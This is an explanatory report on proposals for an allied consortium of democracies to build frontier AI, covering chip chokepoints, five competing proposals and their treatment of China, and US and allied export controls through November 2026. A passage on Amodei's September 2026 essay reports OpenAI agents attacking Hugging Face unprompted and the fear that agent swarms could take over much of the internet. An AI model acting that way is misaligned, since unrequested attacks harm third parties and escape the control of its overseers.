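# An Allied Democratic Consortium for Frontier AI That Later Admits Rivals

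## What an allied AI consortium is, and the background it needs

An allied AI consortium is a proposed project in which the United States and allied governments would jointly own or oversee the development of the world's most capable AI systems. Nobody has set one up. The proposals differ in their details, but the plan behind them has four steps:

1. **A coalition controls the chips.** The governments that host the main firms in the AI chip industry agree on who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them.
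2. **The members build frontier AI together.** They pool money, chips, electricity and researchers in one project and share authority over it.
3. **The project gains a lead.** Outsiders run short of chips, while the members carry out larger training runs than any of them would have managed alone.
4. **The members admit others on terms.** States outside the project, China above all, may join later under rules that the founders wrote.

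Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, values a lead mainly for the extra time it gives, and only partly for winning a race. A developer with no close rival can slow down at a dangerous moment, or pause for a few months, and can refuse to build the most harmful applications. The same concern explains the offer to outside states, which have less reason to steal the project's technology or cut corners on safety to catch up if they gain something from the project.

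### Frontier AI, AGI and model weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines it in a way a regulator could apply, as models that took more computing power to train than any before them and that may endanger national security. A frontier model will usually no longer count as one a year or two later.

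Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a goal with no fixed definition. Forethought defines it as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can do, more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. Many people use the term for something much weaker. The definition would matter legally because Forethought's draft treaty is interim. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that came sooner, and an expert committee could rule on whether AGI had arrived.

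Developers produce AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power (compute). In training, a developer runs an algorithm over enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic calculation. According to Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10²¹ FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of chips of the H100 class (Nvidia's leading product when he wrote), five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

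Training a model produces a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the compute used in training, so a rival with few chips could gain a great deal from a single theft. Proposals for a consortium therefore pair control of chips with strict security for the weights.

### Why frontier training is hard to hide and possible to block

The plan depends on the physical size of the sites used for training. In early 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues) described AI supercomputers as clusters of tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that cover up to several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. It gave the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. An autumn 2026 article by the French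 technology site Clubic, *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, puts the computing clusters now under construction in the United States at around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor and some forty times the Amazon figure. Sites of that scale need permits, power lines and cooling plant, and most of what gets built is visible by satellite.

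Sastry and colleagues list limits to the visibility of data centres. A government could put one underground or inside another industrial site. An observer who finds the building still does not know which models its owner trains there, because most data centres also run ordinary computing jobs, and only the owner's records could separate the two. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many smaller sites, which would weaken the whole approach.

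Chips also differ from the other inputs in that a seller can withhold them. When one person uses a chip, less of its capacity is left for everyone else, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect any user. Algorithms and data spread easily once someone has published them. The US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed.

Very few firms make advanced chips, so their governments can cut off other countries' supply as a tool of foreign policy. A stage of production that so few firms control is called a chokepoint. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. To print the finest circuit patterns, it relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia, an American company, designed over 90% of data-centre graphics processors. These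 market shares are almost three years old, but they explain where the idea came from. Belfield, who also worked on the Sastry paper, compares the chip industry with the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

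### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Governments and commentators use words such as "alliance", "coalition" and "partnership" for arrangements that commit their members to very different things.

A **supply-chain agreement** covers the goods that others use to build AI. Its members promise to protect chips, machines, minerals or know-how, and sometimes to deny them to outsiders. The current example is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026 under Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), from the Turkish broadcaster A News, lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to safeguard sensitive technology and infrastructure and to form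 working groups. American statements about the declaration use the term "Super Intelligence", which is the Trump administration's official name for AI, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). AI researchers use the same term for AI far beyond human ability.

A **regulatory club** concerns the conduct of developers. Its members apply common rules on testing, security or reporting to the companies in their territory, and the companies go on building the models. Belfield sketches a strong form, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would monitor whether national rules met a shared standard. The Paris call for AI safety and security, which France led in late 2026, is a weak form. Canada, Norway, the Netherlands and a few other governments endorsed it together with ten AI companies,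 and the companies agreed to some independent testing and to early warnings of danger. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed. The text binds nobody, as Global News reported in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*

In a **joint development project**, the members pay for the machines, hire or contract the researchers, and own the results. The usual precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose founders pooled their budgets because no small country could afford a large particle accelerator. Belfield accepts the comparison on cost but rejects it on security, because physicists at CERN do not produce a strategic asset that a member might turn against its neighbours. Sharing machines is a smaller step than sharing an AI model.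 Canada recently joined EuroHPC, through which European states buy supercomputers together. Canadian researchers can now apply for time on those machines, but each user trains its own systems.

A further condition is a **monopoly on development**, meaning that nobody outside the project trains frontier models. The monopoly can be legal, if states promise not to train such models, or practical, if no outsider has enough chips. Forethought's draft treaty would forbid members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval, and non-members would have to accept the same limit to receive benefits. Without a monopoly, a joint project would be one more competitor, though a large one, and its members could not count on having time to slow down. A single company or state could also hold a monopoly without a joint project, which is why Forethought wants a monopoly only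 if there are also checks on the leading country.

The arrangements can overlap. Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states without approved AI regulation could not import advanced chips. This supply-chain agreement would enforce the rules of a regulatory club. Even so, a state's signing one agreement is poor evidence that it would join another. A state that promises to guard its chip factories gives up little that it wanted to keep, and may still refuse to accept a monopoly, which would require it to give up the right to build frontier AI for itself.

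### The alternatives to an allied project

An allied consortium can be compared with three other ways of developing frontier AI. With regulated private firms, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep building frontier systems within limits set by governments. In a US government project, Washington would sponsor and direct the work without sharing control with other states. In a UN-led project, states with all kinds of political systems, including China, would oversee development.

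Belfield ranks an allied project against private and national ones on seven properties. He places it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. He places it second for security, because a single state can impose stricter controls on staff and buildings, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Forethought tentatively reaches a similar preference. It worries most about the comparison with well-regulated companies, because a consortium could be slow and bureaucratic and would concentrate a great deal of power.

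### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to be part of any joint frontier AI project. The US government deals with its AI companies through voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the most recent, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October, the United States led sixteen other countries in endorsing the Kyoto Vision, which covers research institutions, scientific talent and the use of AI in science, according to *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (IANS, 2026).

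The nearest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative, which seven EU states launched on 2 December. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, as the Élysée announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says the initiative will work on frontier models and expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027, but its resources suggest something more modest. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports over €1 billion in money, computing time and engineering help, and a plan, still under study, for 100 million processor-hours a year. That would run about 11,400 chips around the clock, fewer than Amazon's cluster of early 2024 contained.

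### Three assumptions

The four-step plan works only if three things are true, and later sections test each of them.

**Chips give lasting leverage.** Compute has to remain the scarce input long enough for the founders to build a lead and negotiate from it. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would lose much of their point if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved enough to make up for missing chips, or if developers could train across scattered sites. Denying a state chips also gives it a strong motive to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues report that some analysts think a manufacturer could produce high-end chips without ASML's machines, though much less efficiently.

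**The allies hold together.** A chokepoint works only while every government that controls part of it follows the common policy. Forethought suggests that allies could win a share of control by threatening to withhold lithography machines from the United States, or to supply China instead. The threat is credible only if the allies might carry it out, and doing so would end the coalition. The allies also face a risk from the United States, which could take over the shared data centres once the project had succeeded.

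**The excluded power prefers joining to racing or attacking.** A government in Beijing would compare junior membership with what it could get by refusing. It might build its own frontier systems with the chips it had. If it expected the chip shortage to ease, waiting would look better than accepting rules that others wrote. It might also consider force, and the size and visibility that let outsiders find a frontier data centre would also help an attacker find it. Belfield expects an allied project to provoke less conflict than a purely American one. But Forethought concedes that an allied project is less likely than a UN-led one to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or war.

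## Five proposals and where they differ on China

Five proposals from 2023 to 2026 relate to the four-step plan, but only the latest contains all four steps. In all five, control of chips gives a coalition power over who can build frontier AI. They differ on China, which is a possible co-founder in one and a permanent outsider in another.

The earliest proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), called for a single secure facility to develop the world's advanced AI while everyone else stopped. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a regulatory club led by the United States and its democratic allies. In September 2024, Belfield proposed a partnership of allied governments and companies. A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In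 January 2026, Forethought proposed an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite consortium of that name.

| Proposal | Who founds it | Does it build AI? | Does it ban rival development? | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | An initial coalition, possibly with the United States and China at its head | Yes, in one facility | Yes, worldwide, above a compute limit | Possible founder |
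| Chips for Peace, O'Keefe, July 2024 | The United States and its democratic allies | No, it regulates companies that do | No general ban, but members try to keep high-risk systems from non-members | Undecided |
| Allied partnership, Belfield, September 2024 | The United States, allies including Taiwan, and companies | Yes | No, but the project gets first or sole call on the newest chips | Outside, with arms-control agreements |
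| Entente, Amodei, October 2024 | The United States and other democracies | Not jointly; companies do | No, but members deny adversaries chips | Outside until it stops competing |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought, January 2026 | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | Yes, through companies under contract | Yes for members; other states lose benefits if they break the limit | Invited, but not as a founder |

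### Banning other projects or regulating them

Hausenloy and colleagues go furthest. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to train a model above a set amount of compute. They suggested 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so companies could not have trained another model of that size. Governments that signed the treaty would order cloud providers, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to refuse larger runs. Because chips become cheaper and more powerful, the members would also keep a directory of AI chips. They would block exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to any state that refused to sign or broke the rules.

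Researchers at the facility would start with models roughly as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people could interpret and keep within known limits. They would move to more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The facility would have no internet connection and would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore.

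*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that restates the idea, gives the reasoning more plainly. A global cap on compute would let the consortium do its research without being drawn into a race, whereas an allied project would have to gain the same time by staying ahead of its competitors. This difference explains why the MAGIC proposal is so open to China. A moratorium that China ignored would be worth little, and Hausenloy and colleagues wanted the founders to promise early and credibly that every nation could take part.

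Joining the moratorium would not give a country a place in the laboratory, however. The consortium would admit only a small group of screened researchers to its most advanced work, for fear of leaks. China could therefore help found MAGIC and still know little about what happened inside it. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to this. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and build a treaty on them.

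O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a club that would build nothing itself. Its members would make three commitments. Each would regulate frontier AI on its own territory to a common standard meant to prevent catastrophes. The states that gained most from AI would share the gains, for example as cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to models. Together the members would keep high-risk systems away from non-members through export controls, security rules for model weights and perhaps restrictions built into chips.

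Each commitment would fail without the others. If members regulated their own companies but sold chips to anyone, a developer could work in a country with lax rules, and the members would bear the burden of regulation without getting the safety. If they only regulated and withheld chips, other countries would get nothing in return for complying, and Chinese technology with fewer conditions attached might look more attractive. O'Keefe relies on benefit-sharing to win those countries over.

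Benefit-sharing creates its own danger, because a state could accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that are generous but do not help a state that defects. For instance, the members could cut off a departing state's access to a model running in their own data centres, but could hardly recover a shipment of chips. Without common safety rules, the members would also be spreading systems that nobody had properly checked.

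O'Keefe models enforcement of the package on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A central body would publish standards, and each state would write them into its own law. Experts from the central body and other member states would check compliance. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

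O'Keefe concedes that the scheme works best when private companies do most of the development. A government may be lenient with a national champion, and is even less likely to regulate its own AI programme strictly. If states took over frontier development for national security, as the allied-project proposals recommend, a regulatory club would be much less effective.

### The case for allies over companies, one state or the UN

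Belfield and Forethought both want governments to build frontier AI together, and defend the idea by comparing it with the likely alternatives. Belfield ranks three kinds of Western project: private companies, a single national government and a US-led group of allies.

| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
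| Avoiding races | Allied | Private | National |
| Keeping the peace | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Security | National | Allied | Private |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

Companies rank last on legitimacy because a private firm would make decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that it would share the benefits. They also protect their models less well than a state could, and competition pushes them to release products quickly. Belfield ranks them first on feasibility because corporate projects already exist.

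A national project does best on security but worst on racing, peace and misuse. It would concentrate power in one government, and other states might fear that this government would use its AI against them. Belfield expects that including allies would reduce that fear, because a leader planning a surprise attack would have to bring several governments and companies into the plan and would struggle to keep it secret.

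The ranks are Belfield's own judgement, and he does not weigh the properties against one another. The allied project ranks first on five of the seven, but that does not make it the best choice if its last place on feasibility means it will never start. The comparison covers only projects that Western countries might run, so first place for keeping the peace means that Belfield expects less conflict from the allied project than from a purely American or corporate one. The rank does not show how much conflict would remain, or whether a project that included China would have less.

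Forethought fills part of that gap by including a UN-led project among its alternatives. It argues that a coalition of democracies would be easier to set up than a UN-led project, would have to concede less to authoritarian governments, and could not get stuck in the Security Council. It admits that the coalition would have less legitimacy and would be less likely to include China.

Its main argument against a purely American project is that a government with sole control of AI far beyond human ability might use it to establish a permanent dictatorship, at home or over the whole world. In a coalition, each country would fear that another might dominate it, so it would insist on checks before joining. Forethought also thinks few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. One country might happen to elect a leader who does, but the typical leader in a group of democracies is unlikely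 to want this.

Forethought argues for a joint project over private companies, even well-regulated ones, mainly because a joint project would be more likely to be the only one at the frontier, and so to have time to deal with AI systems that do not do what their developers intend. Government involvement could also improve security. The drawbacks would be less innovation and a greater concentration of power, which a government could abuse.

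Forethought and Belfield both judge that companies are the easiest to steal from, an allied project is harder, and a national one is probably the hardest because fewer parties have access. Both also say that pooling resources would give the allies a bigger lead, but worry that a joint project would be bureaucratic. Belfield's preferred model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid for different levels of access and the United States kept the leading role. He notes that the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns. A frontier AI project with the same troubles could lose the lead that justified it, and Forethought lists falling behind competitors among the dangers. Neither Forethought nor Belfield estimates whether the extra money and chips would outweigh the slower decisions.

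Forethought has low confidence in these ideas and expects most of the specifics to be wrong. It describes the note as work in progress from a line of research that its author does not plan to continue.

### Whether China could join

Of the five proposals, only Forethought's would have a group of founders build AI together and then invite rivals into the same project. China would not be a founder, on the presumption that the United States would refuse, but the draft treaty names it among the states the founders would invite. A two-thirds vote could still turn away a state that had offered the necessary money and accepted the rules.

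Forethought leaves Taiwan, home to the chipmaker TSMC, out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, whereas Belfield includes it among the allies that would set up his partnership. Forethought would let Taiwan apply afterwards, under the name Chinese Taipei. Until it joined, the project would give the founders no formal tie to the government whose territory holds the most important factories in their supply chain.

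Belfield has no reason to make that sacrifice, because he does not expect China to join. He thinks adversaries are unlikely to merge their AI projects into an allied one, and he would not welcome them because of the risk of espionage and theft. He calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". Under his proposal, the allies would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

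Belfield offers Beijing reassurance about the allies' intentions. The partnership could tell China when a large training run was due, share edited results of safety tests and perhaps accept inspections. His model is the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear weapons. China would be like the other side in an arms-control agreement, with no share in the project and no part in its decisions.

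Most states that followed the rules could join O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, but he does not decide whether to limit membership to democracies. He says China could force a decision if it succeeded in building its own chip industry, because this would seriously weaken the agreement unless its members admitted China.

China would be invited once it could manage without the members' chips, when they would have the least to bargain with. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a reply to O'Keefe by a postgraduate student at Harvard Law School, recommends including states that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded. It argues that such states might otherwise form a rival coalition and start a new cold war. The reply acknowledges that including them could let sensitive knowledge reach adversaries, the risk that led Belfield to exclude China, but it offers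 no safeguard.

### Amodei's entente and Tegmark's objection

Amodei's proposal of October 2024 was a strategy for governments and did not include a joint laboratory. An entente, or coalition of democracies, would secure its chip supply, expand its AI capacity quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Its lead would give it military superiority and let it offer the benefits of AI to a growing circle of countries in return for their support. Adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. China could therefore take part, but only after it stopped competing.

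Amodei's argument depends on timing. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he put China several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. He expected the decisive period for powerful AI to fall within those years, and so believed that selling chips to China would help it at the worst possible moment. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly credits the democracies' lead in compute to American and allied innovation, together with export controls. Amodei and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in the restrictions, which hold back the company's Chinese competitors.

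In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark answered that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and would damage American national security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which funded Belfield's paper. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the country that won the race would lose control of its AGI, and its people would be no safer than the loser's. He proposes that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and develop AI as a set of controllable tools.

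Amodei and Tegmark disagree about what a lead would achieve. Amodei assumes that a careful developer with extra time could find a safe way to build very powerful AI. The entente is much easier to defend if this would take only a year or two of extra work, because it would then matter a great deal whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it first. It would hardly matter if finding a safe way took decades or proved impossible. In a later post, Tegmark described the AI safety community as increasingly split over this question, with one camp believing that superintelligence is coming anyway and that its own side had better be the one to build it.

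Other critics attack the choice of members. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and objects to strengthening the American military under its present leadership. This criticism applies to every proposal that gives the United States the leading role, though Forethought at least tries to limit American power from inside the project.

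Amodei nevertheless kept to the idea of a coalition in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted the democracies to share supply chains, deny adversaries access and tighten chip controls. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts his account of the dangers but argues that if frontier AI threatens everyone, the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems should lie with a body that involves the United Nations and has legitimacy beyond one coalition. Such a body would bring back the drawbacks for which Forethought rejected a UN-led project, including concessions to authoritarian states.

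### What Amodei changed in September 2026

Almost two years after the entente essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

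He saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when Hausenloy and colleagues proposed their moratorium. He argues that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three parts. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order, so talks with China could start before the democracies have agreed among themselves.

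This gives China a different role from the one it had in the entente, where it would come to terms after falling hopelessly behind. Amodei now writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). That cooperation would have to start while both countries were still developing frontier AI. Falcucci writes in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Amodei refers to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons as rivals. Amodei's position is now closer to Belfield's, with agreements between opponents and no shared project, and he does not offer China membership of anything.

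*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei still wants Washington to refuse China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that the size of the democracies' lead limits how far they can slow down without letting China catch up. Amodei therefore now also treats the chip restrictions as a way to buy time for safety work.

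The Chinese government objected to the combination. KPBS reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson spoke of "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times described the essay as a plan to contain China. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying it could let China overtake the United States. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei has not said how an agreement could avoid that while the United States keeps both its lead and its chip restrictions.

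## Turning chip export controls into a coalition

Governments have started on only the first step of the plan, common control of the chip supply chain. Each government writes its own binding export controls, and the joint declarations that the United States signs with its partners are not binding. The consortium proposals require a coalition whose rules are both shared and binding.

### How firms make an AI chip

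An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia's engineers decide how to arrange tens of billions of transistors, but the company owns no chip factory. AMD, Google and Amazon design competing chips. All four companies are American, as are Synopsys and Cadence, which sell much of the software that chip designers use.

A factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer with a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines print the finest layers. Its older immersion machines use longer-wavelength light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can print finer patterns with an immersion machine by exposing the same layer several times, though this takes longer and ruins more chips. Governments therefore argue over sales of the older machines too.

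Lithography is one of hundreds of steps in fabrication. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of the machines that deposit thin layers of material and etch parts of them away. Outside China, only Samsung and Intel try to match TSMC's most advanced production.

The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In the last stage, advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a common base. TSMC also does much of this work.

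| Stage | Main suppliers | Government with direct authority | Signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Yes |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands | No |
| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung and Intel at a distance | Taiwan; South Korea, United States | Taiwan no, the others yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Yes |
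| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor | Taiwan, United States | Taiwan no, United States yes |

For a government that wants to cut off a rival, the firms' exact market shares, which change from year to year, matter less than how many other places the rival could buy from. The Dutch government can stop exports of extreme ultraviolet machines on its own, but South Korea and the United States would have to act together to stop exports of memory.

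The United States has more authority than the table shows. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with American software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory uses both, so Washington can bar TSMC from supplying a Chinese customer even if Taiwanese law allows the sale. Because the United States can act without its allies' consent, it has less need for a coalition, and the allies have a grievance.

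### From American rules to allied ones

The modern controls date from 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted sales of advanced chips and of computers containing them. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the bureau said the controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips.

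The second aim needed allied help. If American toolmakers stopped selling to Chinese factories while ASML and Tokyo Electron kept selling, the Americans would lose the business and China would still get many of its machines. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to impose their own restrictions. Japan's took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. They signed no treaty, and each government kept the power to grant licences and change its own control list.

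Allied controls also influenced American ones. In October 2023 the United States added equipment for making certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match what Japan and the Netherlands already restricted, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The same revision closed a gap in the 2022 chip rule, which had relied partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so a designer could slow that connection and keep selling. The new test was performance density, which relates computing power to the chip's area. The United States also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch shipments that reached China through third parties.

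Export controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and holding back its chip industry. This resembles the third step of the consortium plan, in which outsiders run short of chips, but no consortium existed to use the time gained.

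A month later the Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world. Its AI diffusion rule, published on 13 January 2025, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close partners got the best terms, while data-centre operators in many other countries faced national caps on the chips they could receive. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of advanced AI models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

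The diffusion rule came closer than any other measure to the club O'Keefe imagined, because a country's access to chips depended on its standing and on how well its data centres protected them. But Washington decided each country's standing, and countries outside the top tier had no say in it. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The older controls on China stayed in force.

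### Licensing the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic used in training and has more memory.

It is unclear how many H200s have reached Chinese buyers since then. A licence allows a sale, but Chinese companies may choose not to buy, or their government may not let them. The decision still matters to the coalition because the United States had asked its allies to give up sales to China for security reasons, and was now taking a share of the revenue from its own sales.

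### Pax Silica, December 2025 to November 2026

The United States launched Pax Silica in the same month as the H200 announcement. Japan had already promised its support in a joint document signed in Washington on 11 December (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The seven founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Qatar became the eighth on 12 January (MeriTalk), and by August there were 25.

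The signatories of the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* said they would reduce excessive dependencies, improve investment security and protect sensitive technology. They also encouraged partnerships across the technology supply chain, including compute, semiconductors and "frontier foundation models". These partnerships are the closest the text comes to a joint AI project, but it names no model, budget or laboratory, and the cooperation it describes relies heavily on private companies.

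Pax Silica offered partners access instead of the quotas set by the diffusion rule. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this an about-turn and noted in March that the initiative had no licensing requirements. The softer approach helped it grow. The Netherlands joined in June, and the European Commission signed for the whole EU the same week (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan sent representatives to that month's summit in Washington but did not sign, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026).

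Ten of the participants went further on 15 November with the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department's text, which Tulsa Today reprinted, mostly defines what the signatories want to protect. It defines "sensitive technologies" as goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to the AI supply chain that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy supply, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

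The signatories call the protection of these things "a shared endeavor" and reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which leaves each government with its own export rules. The text specifies no chip, performance threshold or forbidden destination. VOA (2026) reported that the signatories would work together to stop theft and smuggling, but the text does not commit them to any specific action on either. It does not mention China, whose foreign ministry nevertheless criticised exclusive groupings.

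The participants also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department listed five proposed subjects:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure industrial hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

None of the five groups is about training a model together. Export controls could come up in the third or fifth, though this is not stated in the text.

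Taiwan and the Netherlands were the most important absentees, since TSMC and ASML are the two tightest chokepoints in the supply chain. Germany, whose firm Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's most advanced machines, was also absent. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by A News. It is unclear whether they have.

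Only five of the ten signatories (the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea) are among the nine founders that Forethought proposed. The other four proposed founders, Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands, were absent from San Francisco. India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also took part.

Pax Silica includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies whose rulers do not answer to an elected legislature, so it is not a coalition of democracies. Their money and energy make them natural members of a supply-chain agreement. A joint AI project is different, because Forethought's argument that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators gives no reassurance about hereditary rulers. If Washington turned Pax Silica into a consortium with its present members, it would lose part of the case for building AI with allies.

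### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, the day after the signing, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It took effect on 19 November. American controls already covered chips shipped to China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. But as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad, for example in Southeast Asia.

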